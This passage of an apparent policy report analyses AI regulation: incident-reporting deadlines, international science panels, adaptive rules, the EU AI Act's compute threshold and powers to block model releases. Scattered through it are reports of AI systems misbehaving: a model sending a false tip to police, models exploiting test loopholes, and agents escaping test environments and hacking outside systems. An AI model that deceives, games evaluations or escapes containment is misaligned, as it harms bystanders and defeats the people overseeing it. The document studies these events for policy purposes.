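| AI Incident Reporting Act (a US bill) | Frontier developers tell the Commerce Secretary | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | 7 days |

A case from July 2026 exposed a gap in these seemingly strict deadlines. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

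A seven-day or even a 72-hour deadline might have done little to make Anthropic notice sooner, because the AI rules generally start the clock when a company learns of an incident. A company that doesn't check its records can therefore stay within the law for months. The FAA's wording is better because its 10-day deadline runs from the violation or from when the person "became aware or should have been aware" of it. Similar wording in AI laws would give companies a reason to check their records.

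California's law probably didn't cover the false tip, because it defines a critical safety incident mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, and nobody was hurt. Aviation collects reports of near misses because they show what is likely to go wrong before anyone dies. The false tip was a near miss too, since a more believable one could have sent detectives after an innocent person. Testing new frontier models before release would not have helped much either, because Haiku 4.5 was a small model that had been on the market since October 2025.

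Lawmakers can't simply copy the aviation system. Pilots who report a mistake mostly fear the regulator, which can remove much of that fear by promising not to punish honest errors, whereas employees who report an AI company mostly fear the company. SB 53 therefore forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a serious danger to the authorities. Other employees may have to rely on general employment law. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who used it monthly updates. In the EU, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

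The legal right to report concerns outside the company matters more than an internal reporting channel. OpenAI's executives dismissed internal warnings before the July breach, and an anonymous form would have sent the same warnings to the same executives.

### How scientific panels gather evidence

Most governments have no testing institute and cannot tell whether a company's account of its model is accurate. They depend on other people's findings, which two international groups now collect for them.

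The International AI Safety Report began with the AI summit Britain hosted in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads it. The second edition, published in February 2026, had more than 30 writers. Outside specialists read early drafts. Companies, civil society groups, and experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations then reviewed the whole text. The writers considered the comments but had full control over the content.

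This process catches errors, but it is slow. The first edition appeared in January 2025, more than a year before the second. Bengio and two colleagues admitted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single annual report could not keep up, and they began publishing shorter updates between editions. The writers also summarise existing research, so they have to wait for others to do that research.

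The United Nations has a separate group, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, for three-year terms, according to Minkara. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the vote was 117 to 2. Russia and China voted in favour. Paraguay and the United States, which has the most leading AI companies, voted against, before the panel had published anything.

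The members serve in their personal capacities, and the UN cannot review or change their findings. They are not allowed to study military uses of AI, which is a large gap, and they describe evidence without recommending policies. They produced their preliminary report by 1 July 2026, less than five months after their terms began. The report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks AI could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become about three to eight times as long in a year, so an annual report can be badly out of date before the next one appears.

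The panel can also publish short briefs. On 21 September it released one on the Hugging Face breach, about two months after OpenAI disclosed its part. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, says that three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: an AI system had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that let it do so. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not treat uncertainty as proof of safety either. Two months is fast for 40 experts from around the world, but Trump had announced his AI Force two days before the brief came out.

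Governments should give agreement between the two groups less weight than agreement between fully independent ones. Bengio helps lead both, and at least two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. Some overlap is inevitable in a field with few suitable experts.

The search for consensus can also make a report less precise. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) complains that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. He fears that policies based on this definition will overlook them too. The objection is partly right, though the panel's report attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

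### When governments know and still do not act

When the UN panel published its report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know." He also told governments not to wait, according to UN News (2026). Bengio had told Transformer in February that "the ball is in policymakers' hands". As of early December, Congress still had not passed a law on frontier models.

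One reason is that these reports leave the hardest decisions to someone else. The UN panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance measures, from codes of ethics to binding laws, but found that their real-world effects were rarely measured. A minister who accepts everything in the report still doesn't know which law to propose. Both panels also avoid recommending policies, which probably helps them keep the support of countries that otherwise disagree. NASA's alerts leave much less to decide. Each describes one hazard and goes to an organisation that can fix it, so Los Angeles airport knew what to do about its painted "X".

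Even experts can be slow to act on a risk they know about. AISI provided staff for the secretariat of the Safety Report, which had a chapter on losing control of AI and described models exploiting loopholes in tests. Five months later, the institute ran its cyber test with internet access and disabled the model's cyber safeguards. It added real-time monitoring only after its AI agents had acted against real people.

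## Can rules be written to update themselves?

Governments write rules for the technology of the moment, and the Delaney Clause showed how long a country can be stuck with an outdated one. Adaptive regulation is meant to shorten the time it takes to update such rules by including a planned procedure for reviewing and changing them. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends it as the default for new technologies, because governments know least about them at the start and the technologies keep changing.

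### The main devices

Legislators have five common ways to write rules that update themselves. They differ in who makes the change and what happens if nobody makes it.

| Device | How it works | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | An agency must re-examine a rule by a set date | The old rule stays |
| Sunset clause | The rule expires on a set date unless legislators renew it | The rule disappears |
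| Delegated power | An agency may change technical details, such as a threshold, without a new law | The old detail stays |
| Codes and standards | The law sets a general duty, and experts write and revise the details elsewhere | Companies have an outdated document, or none |
| Regulatory sandbox | A regulator lets a few firms try new products under supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules | The trial ends and the general rules stay |

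The last column matters because slow institutions often do nothing. If nobody completes a review, the country is in the same position as it would be under an ordinary statute. A sunset clause forces a decision, but it also lets anyone who can block the renewal vote get rid of the rule.

### How the ozone treaty tightened its own limits

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that followed the ozone warning, contains one of the most successful procedures of this kind. It works in four steps:

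1. At least every four years, expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs.
2. A government proposes new limits, and the treaty's secretariat circulates them at least six months before the next meeting.
3. The parties try to agree by consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough, though since the early 1990s it has had to include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
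4. The United Nations notifies every party, and the new limits usually take effect six months later.

The Montreal Protocol calls such a change an adjustment. Its text, quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, makes these decisions "binding on all Parties". A country that voted against an adjustment cannot opt out, and no parliament has to ratify it. For example, the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records changes that the parties adopted on 7 December 1995 and that bound all of them from 5 August 1996, eight months later.

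The parties used the procedure five times in the 1990s. The first two rounds transformed the limits on CFCs. This table gives the amount that developed countries could use, as a share of their 1986 level:

| Year | Original treaty, 1987 | After London, June 1990 | After Copenhagen, November 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| 2000 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The phase-out exempted a few essential uses, such as asthma inhalers, and gave developing countries longer to comply. Even so, in just over five years the parties went from agreeing to halve CFC use to agreeing to end it, and moved the final deadline up to 1996.

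An adjustment can change only the limits on chemicals already in the treaty. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. At the London meeting, the parties adopted both kinds of change on the same day. The adjustment bound every party from March 1991, while the amendment, which added more chemicals and a fund to help poorer countries, did not take effect until August 1992. In 2016 the parties agreed on another amendment, to cut the greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs in many products. The United States took six years to ratify it.

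Governments could fairly safely give up their right to refuse an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol, because they knew which chemicals it could affect and could measure them in tonnes. Few companies made CFCs, and substitutes were being developed. An AI treaty could easily copy the voting rule, but it would also need to regulate something as easy to measure as those chemicals.

### How often do American rules adapt?

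McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that did something similar. A programme qualified if the government had committed in advance to re-examining a rule from scratch and made a systematic effort to collect new evidence for the review. They found 32 candidates through reports, lawyers and officials. Five qualified, covering air quality, aviation safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal feed.

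Six of the other candidates were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had done so. Other agencies changed rules without gathering new evidence, or gathered evidence that led to no changes. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies of how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no rule that anyone had adjusted as a result.

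Because the search was informal, it may have missed some good programmes. But it started from programmes that people had recommended as examples of review, so the share among all American rules is probably far below 5 in 32.

In all five that qualified, outsiders, usually Congress, imposed the procedure on the agencies, and the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide what to do about it. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates air crashes but cannot rewrite aviation rules. Congress made it independent in 1975, after cargo doors had failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners and critics had accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice. It has since issued well over 10,000 recommendations, and the authorities have carried out more than 80% of them.

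### The five-year review of air quality

The most developed of the five programmes covers six common air pollutants. In 1977 Congress ordered the EPA to review its health limits for them every five years, a detail legislators added at the last minute. For each review, EPA scientists summarise the evidence on a pollutant, and a committee of outside scientists checks their work. Policy officials then consider whether to recommend a new limit to the head of the agency.

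The EPA has not kept to the schedule. McCray and colleagues found that it began several reviews only after opponents sued and judges ordered it to proceed. For particulate matter, which is fine airborne dust and soot, the law required the EPA to complete nine reviews between 1980 and 2020. It finished five, in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, or about one every eight years.

The reviews were useful even though they were late. The EPA first regulated all visible smoke and dust together. As studies showed that smaller particles did more harm, it switched to particles under 10 micrometres across and later added limits for those under 2.5. The prospect of another review also gave Congress a reason to fund a ten-year research programme on the health effects of particles. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that clean-air rules produced about three-quarters of the measured benefits of all federal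 regulation, and that controlling particles produced about 90% of those clean-air benefits. On these estimates, particle limits account for roughly two-thirds of the total, though the uncertainties are very large.

McCray and colleagues suggest that a cycle longer than five years may be good enough for air pollution because the science moves slowly, but it would be too long for AI. If computing power doubles every nine months, as sales of AI chips have done recently, it would double 11 times in a gap of eight and a quarter years, an increase of about 2,000-fold.

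### Evidence on sunset clauses

Sunset clauses are meant to prevent missed reviews by making a rule expire unless the legislature renews it in time. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 American states passed laws that would close state agencies on a set date unless legislators renewed them. In *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (1990), the political scientist Richard Kearney found that 12 of the 36 had since repealed or suspended the process. Reviewing the agencies took a lot of time, which legislators needed for other work.

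Renewal can also become a formality. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the government new surveillance powers and set 16 of the provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, it made 14 of them permanent.

The opposite failure, in which a rule lapses even though most legislators support it, is more worrying for safety rules. A US federal programme required about 3,200 high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote, and the programme lapsed. A sunset clause therefore suits an emergency power, where a lapse does little harm, better than a rule that people rely on for protection.

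### Evidence on sandboxes

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened its regulatory sandbox in 2016, and dozens of countries have since set up their own. Firms with a new financial product could try it on a limited number of real customers while the regulator watched. In the first year, 146 firms applied, 50 got in and 41 tested a product.

In *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues compared firms that had entered a regulatory sandbox with similar firms that had not. Entering raised the amount of capital a firm attracted by about 15% and its chance of raising any by about 50%. The comparison is imperfect because the regulator chose which firms entered and may have picked the more promising ones. A sandbox also helps rules adapt only if the regulator learns from it and changes them, and investment figures don't show whether that happened.

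In *Why innovation needs smarter governance, not just faster tech*, Winickoff and King describe a case closer to that aim. Dutch authorities let companies and researchers test connected and self-driving vehicles in real conditions, then adjusted policy and technical standards based on what they learned. The case is an illustration, not a measured result, but it includes the step of revising the rules, which the British figures don't cover.

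A sandbox also assumes that any harm stays inside the trial. That assumption is reasonable for a payment app with a few hundred customers but much less so for frontier models, since OpenAI's broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026.

### How ChatGPT interrupted the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses all of these devices except a sunset clause for the whole law. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by their use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for high-risk ones such as screening job applicants, and set few for the rest.

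That approach works less well for a model that can screen applicants, write poetry and find software flaws. Currie and colleagues recount that after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the EU sped up its negotiations to deal with such models. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a chapter that regulates them according to their capabilities.

| Date | Step |
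|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final law |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses begin, 16 months later than planned |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products begin, 12 months later than planned |

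Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the rules on models became enforceable in August 2026. That was more than five years after the proposal. Legislators could adapt the draft to ChatGPT only because they had not finished it. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT two years later, the EU would have needed a second law.

### Can the EU keep its threshold up to date?

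The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic computer calculations. Legislators expected this threshold to become outdated. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* requires the Commission to change it "when necessary", for example when algorithms improve or chips become more efficient, and lets the Commission add other measures of capability.

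The procedure is quick by legal standards. The Commission adopts a change, known as a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either body can extend that period to six months or revoke the Commission's power to make such changes. Like a Montreal adjustment, a delegated act avoids a new round of ratification or legislation. But the official text of 27 July 2026, two years after the law took effect, still had the original number.

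By then the number had become too broad in one way. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold by mid-2025, and computing has become cheaper since. It had also become too narrow. A common estimate of the computing a model needs is:

**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) and used 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) for each one. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained further in reasoning, which roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on mathematics and coding tests. Soon afterwards LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) warned that more efficient methods were undermining the threshold.

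The bigger problem is computing done after training. Bengio and colleagues report that inference-time scaling, which lets a model work through intermediate steps before it answers, has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. But the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* counts only computing meant to improve a model before its release, such as initial training, fine-tuning and making artificial training data.

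By a rough calculation, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations to produce one token, or two for each active parameter. A 1,000-token answer takes 7.4 × 10¹³ operations, and reasoning for 100,000 tokens first takes about 100 times as many. A billion answers with that much reasoning would use more than twice the computing that went into training the model, and none of it would count towards the threshold.

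Extra computing when a model is used can partly replace training. Andy Jones, in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), trained programs to play the board game Hex and found that a program with a tenth of the training could play equally well if it did about 15 times as much computing per game. At that rate, a model with a third of the training needs only about four times as much computing in use. The rate won't be exactly the same for language models, and it surely varies between tasks. But a company that wanted to avoid the EU's strictest duties could train a model to just below the threshold and have it do more computing for each answer. *Adaptive Regulation* lists circumvention among the reactions that regulators of new technologies should expect.

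Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix this, because it would also catch many harmless models. The Commission's better option is to designate individual models whose capabilities match those of models above the threshold. An official scientific panel can alert the Commission to candidates. Someone then has to test the model and defend the decision, which is slower than checking a number against a threshold.

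The threshold is still useful as an early warning. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that developers should know before they finish a model that it will cross the threshold, because they plan their computing in advance. No capability test can provide a warning that early.

### Standards and codes outside the law

The AI Act states many duties in general terms and leaves the details to technical standards. A company that follows an official standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume it has complied unless they can show otherwise.

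Standards are easier to revise than laws, but they can take years to write. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and the extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still unfinished.

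For general-purpose models, the Commission relies on a code of practice and has not requested any standards. Independent experts wrote the code with companies, academics and campaigners, and finished it in July 2025, less than a year after the law took effect. The first standard took more than three years. The experts could work faster partly because the code has less legal force. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Companies that follow the code also don't get a presumption of conformity.

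A quickly written text can also leave questions for later. The code requires companies to divide responsibility for serious risks among their staff. DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, explained how to interpret this commitment in *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), more than a year after the code appeared. The document sets out four kinds of responsibility, for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks, and adds a detailed checklist. This is helpful, and officials could publish it without amending any law, but by then companies had been subject to the underlying duties for 15 months.

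Another weakness is verification. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who complained that the most demanding duties rest on what companies say about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify figures such as how much computing a company had used. Without such checks, even a threshold that is kept up to date depends on companies reporting honestly.

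### Why the EU postponed its own rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay the duties on high-risk AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the EU law that made the change, explains that the standards were late and that many countries had not set up the authorities to supervise companies. Enforcing the duties on time would have made compliance much more expensive.

The Commission's original plan was adaptive. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* explains that the duties would have started after a transition period once the standards were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Legislators replaced this with fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around. They also remove an incentive to delay the standards, because industry experts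 help write them and, under the original plan, finishing late could have postponed their own employers' duties. But the new dates could arrive before the standards are ready.

The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin. From 2 December, the same law also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. The EU took about eight months to pass a law that delayed some duties and responded to a new harm, no longer than a Montreal adjustment takes. Ordinary legislation can move quickly when most of the people involved agree.

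Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the EU asks too much of high-risk systems and has only given itself more time. People who want stricter rules could make a similar complaint. The EU learned that its own preparations were late, but it postponed the duties for high-risk AI without learning much new about the risks they address, which is closer to what McCray and colleagues call changing without learning.

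### What adaptable rules cost

Rules that can change are harder to plan around. A company that prepared for the EU's original deadline spent money earlier than a competitor that counted on a delay. If companies come to expect postponements, fewer will prepare. It also seems unfair for regulators to punish someone for breaking a rule that may soon be softened. McCray and colleagues speculate that firms may prefer a poor rule that stays the same to one that keeps changing and disrupts their plans.

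Each review is also a new chance to lobby. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU for a two-year pause in the AI Act. They got a 16-month delay for some high-risk systems, a 12-month delay for others and no delay for general-purpose models. Large companies can afford to lobby on the same rules every few years, but campaign groups often can't, which may explain why those groups have not pushed harder for scheduled reviews.

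The American air-quality reviews show how much a review's outcome can depend on who is in office. In 2018 the EPA dismissed its panel of outside experts on particle pollution, and in 2020 it left the limits unchanged. The next administration reconsidered them and in 2024 cut the main annual limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. In November 2025, under another president, the EPA asked a court to strike down the 2024 limit. The evidence about particle pollution had not changed enough in seven years to explain these reversals. Separating scientists from decision-makers gives some protection, but only if the decision-makers cannot dismiss the scientists.

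The last drawback is that elected legislators have less control. The European Parliament can block a delegated act but can't amend it, and its members have only a few months to study a text that may be very technical. Parliament has even less say over the code of practice. The 2026 law removed the Commission's power to formally approve the code, on the grounds that the code has limited legal effect. That reasoning is logical, but the code is also the most detailed account of what the EU expects from frontier developers.

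If Congress let the Commerce Department keep an AI threshold up to date, it could not keep the simple veto that the European Parliament has. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that one chamber of Congress cannot veto an agency's decision by itself. Congress can still overturn an agency's rule, but only by passing a new law, which the president can veto. Members of Congress therefore have a reason to write the threshold into the statute themselves, where it would be hardest to change.

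## Who should be able to stop a dangerous release, and how fast?

An up-to-date threshold protects people only if someone can stop a model that crosses it. OpenAI stopped some of its work on Astra, but that decision was up to OpenAI. A government that wants to stop a release without the maker's consent can require a licence beforehand, issue an emergency order once it finds a danger, or ask a court to block the release.

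### Licences, emergency orders and court orders

| Power | Who has to prove what | How long a decision takes | Until then, the product is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before release | The maker must show that the product is safe enough | Usually months | Off the market |
| Emergency order | Officials need evidence of serious danger, and the maker can challenge it afterwards | Hours to days | On the market |
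| Court order | The government must persuade a judge first | Days for a temporary order, months or years for a final one | Usually on the market |

To get a licence to sell a medicine in the United States, a drug company has to supply evidence that the drug is safe and works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide within ten months of accepting a standard application, or six months for an urgent one. If the evidence is unclear, patients have to wait for the drug.

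Aviation regulators, whom Amodei named as a model for AI regulation, use licences and emergency orders. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. One of the planes crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day. On 12 March the FAA still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft", but it grounded them on 13 March, after new evidence linked the two crashes. The US grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA needed nobody's permission and its order took effect at once, but the planes kept flying while it decided whether it had enough evidence.

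Courts can also move quickly. In March 1979 the US government asked a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge issued a temporary order on 9 March and a longer one on 26 March. But in September a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case. An order against an open-weight model would be similarly weak if people had already downloaded it. American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, so the developer might also have a constitutional defence.

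The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is with AI. In August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. Under a licensing system, that doubt would be enough to keep a model off the market, but a government that had to ask a judge to block the release would probably lose if doubt was its only evidence.

### How the US government restricted models in 2026

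President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June, not 1 June as Khan wrote, according to the White House text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order set up a voluntary system based on computer security. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of AI systems' cyber abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they and officials choose together. Those partners get the model before the public does, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

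Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called the order a major change from the administration's hands-off approach. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR Group, Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but backed out hours beforehand, reportedly because his adviser David Sacks had concerns. BGR describes the June version as scaled back, but Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found the two versions nearly identical, so any changes were small.

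The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Yet that summer officials used export controls to suspend Anthropic models and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, which it then released in stages. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a bill that requires government approval for each release as, in effect, formalising what the administration already did.

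In October Trump added the Super Intelligence Force. Carter reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined its leader, Jay Clayton. The force has since agreed on deadlines with AI companies for hiring auditors, but Congress has not passed a law giving it the power to stop a release.

The American approach was faster than any legislature or new regulator could have been. The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary system, and officials were already restricting models in June and July.

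Its legal basis was much weaker. Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad, and Congress exempted most of these decisions from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review. But that law is meant to keep technology from foreign rivals, so it is a poor fit for a model that might help an American criminal break into an American hospital. OpenAI presumably accepted the delay to GPT-5.6 to stay on good terms with officials who had just suspended a competitor's models. A company that thinks officials have misused the June order cannot sue under it, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

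The process was also hard for outsiders to follow. The test of cyber abilities is classified, and agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) directs readers to an analysis on the legal site Lawfare whose title, "AI Governance by Phone Call", fits the process.

This secrecy leaves plenty of room for favouritism. The Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. AIChief's *Senate Democrats push to enshrine Anthropic's AI guardrails* reports that the company had insisted that the military not use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, while OpenAI had signed a deal. Anthropic went to court, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, accused the administration of trying to kill the company.

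Some months later the same administration suspended Anthropic's models. The suspension doesn't prove retaliation, since Mythos Preview's cyber abilities were a good reason for concern and officials also delayed an OpenAI model. But outsiders can't check whether officials held both companies to the same standard. Officials could also favour particular customers, because a bank they accept as a trusted partner can use a powerful model before its competitors can.

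### Four proposals for a federal law

Members of Congress responded to the Hugging Face breach within days, but passing a law has been harder. On 23 July, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Between the start of summer and mid-September, House committees approved 11 AI bills, but none reached the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate had another kill-switch bill on the way, a proposed ban on superintelligence and a safety bill, but no date for a vote on any of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

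Hashim and colleagues consider three bills serious. Representative Lori Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a draft of the SAFE AI Act the same week.

Anthropic wrote a fourth proposal, which it circulated privately in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web described the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

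| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | The government would have to act through a court |
| Tester | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Outside evaluators, who would need no licence |
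| Power to block | Yes, for dangerous models | Yes, and no release without approval | Yes, by the Commerce Secretary | Only after showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
| State law | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Overrides some state laws; Anthropic is rewriting this part |
| Status and start date | Revised November 2026; not passed | Introduced 3 December 2026; not passed | Draft; emergency orders almost at once, most duties after 18 months | Not introduced |

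The proposals differ most in what the government must show to stop a release. The MONITOR Act would keep a model off the market until the government approves it, while Anthropic's draft would allow its sale unless the government wins in court. The FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model but sets no binding safety standards, so a company could argue at length about what counts as dangerous. The SAFE AI Act would set such standards, along with a liability rule and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow.

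Anthropic's test would be hard to meet. If a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, the government might not know of any novice who was about to try, and a judge might not call the risk imminent. The draft is also weaker than what Amodei seemed to want in June, since the FAA can ground an aircraft without asking a judge. In Anthropic's defence, it had recently learned what it is like to depend on the goodwill of officials, and a judge would provide some protection against a political decision.

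Only the SAFE draft clearly deals with the Hugging Face breach. One of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI had never released, so mandatory approval before release would have come too late. Under SAFE, government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally.

SAFE would also require the most of CAISI, which is tiny. Khan argues that a check before release is only as good as the agency's ability to keep up with every new model. But there are only about five frontier developers, and Khan thinks government testers might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main dispute in Senate negotiations this autumn was over who should run the tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in those talks, wanted developers to work with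 government experts.

The other main dispute has been whether federal law should override state law. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, who heads a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, calling this a "generational mistake". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but harmful on balance because it would override state laws. The sponsors narrowed the override in July, and Trahan's November version, which Obernolte has not formally backed, leaves stronger state laws in place. As of September, the Senate negotiators still planned to override state laws.

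### What the SAFE draft's 18 months would cost

The growth formula implies that the AI chips sold each quarter would have four times as much computing power by the time most of SAFE's duties began. At the rates the UN panel cited, AI could by then complete software tasks about 6 to 23 times as long.

The delay would be longer, because the 18 months begin only when the bill becomes law. Any bill Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. If the next Congress passed SAFE in June 2027, most of its duties would begin in December 2028, two years after the draft appeared. By then, quarterly chip sales would represent about six times as much computing power.

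Congress can sometimes go faster. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that Obernolte and Trahan took seven weeks to turn the central part of their June draft into the first FRONTIER Act. But Democrats will take control of Congress in January, and to enact a law they would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Of the three bills, only SAFE has sponsors from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor.

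It helps that the emergency power would start almost immediately. It would cover models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). But if the government evaluators arrived 18 months later, the Commerce Secretary would until then have to use this power with little information beyond what companies volunteered.

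Some of the delay is reasonable. Europe's standards bodies took more than three years to publish their first AI standard, and CAISI would have to hire many people. But companies can give evaluators access to their models before the standards are finished. Congress could move the access requirement up to the first few months and leave the rest of the timetable alone.

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

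Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Developers don't need a licence to release a model, so the Commission has to build a case before it can intervene. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

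The Commission has been slower than the White House. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month, because both had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach more than four months earlier.

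A formal investigation can take much longer than that. Under its law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and issued its first fine in December 2025. At the recent pace of chip sales, two years would again mean roughly sixfold growth.

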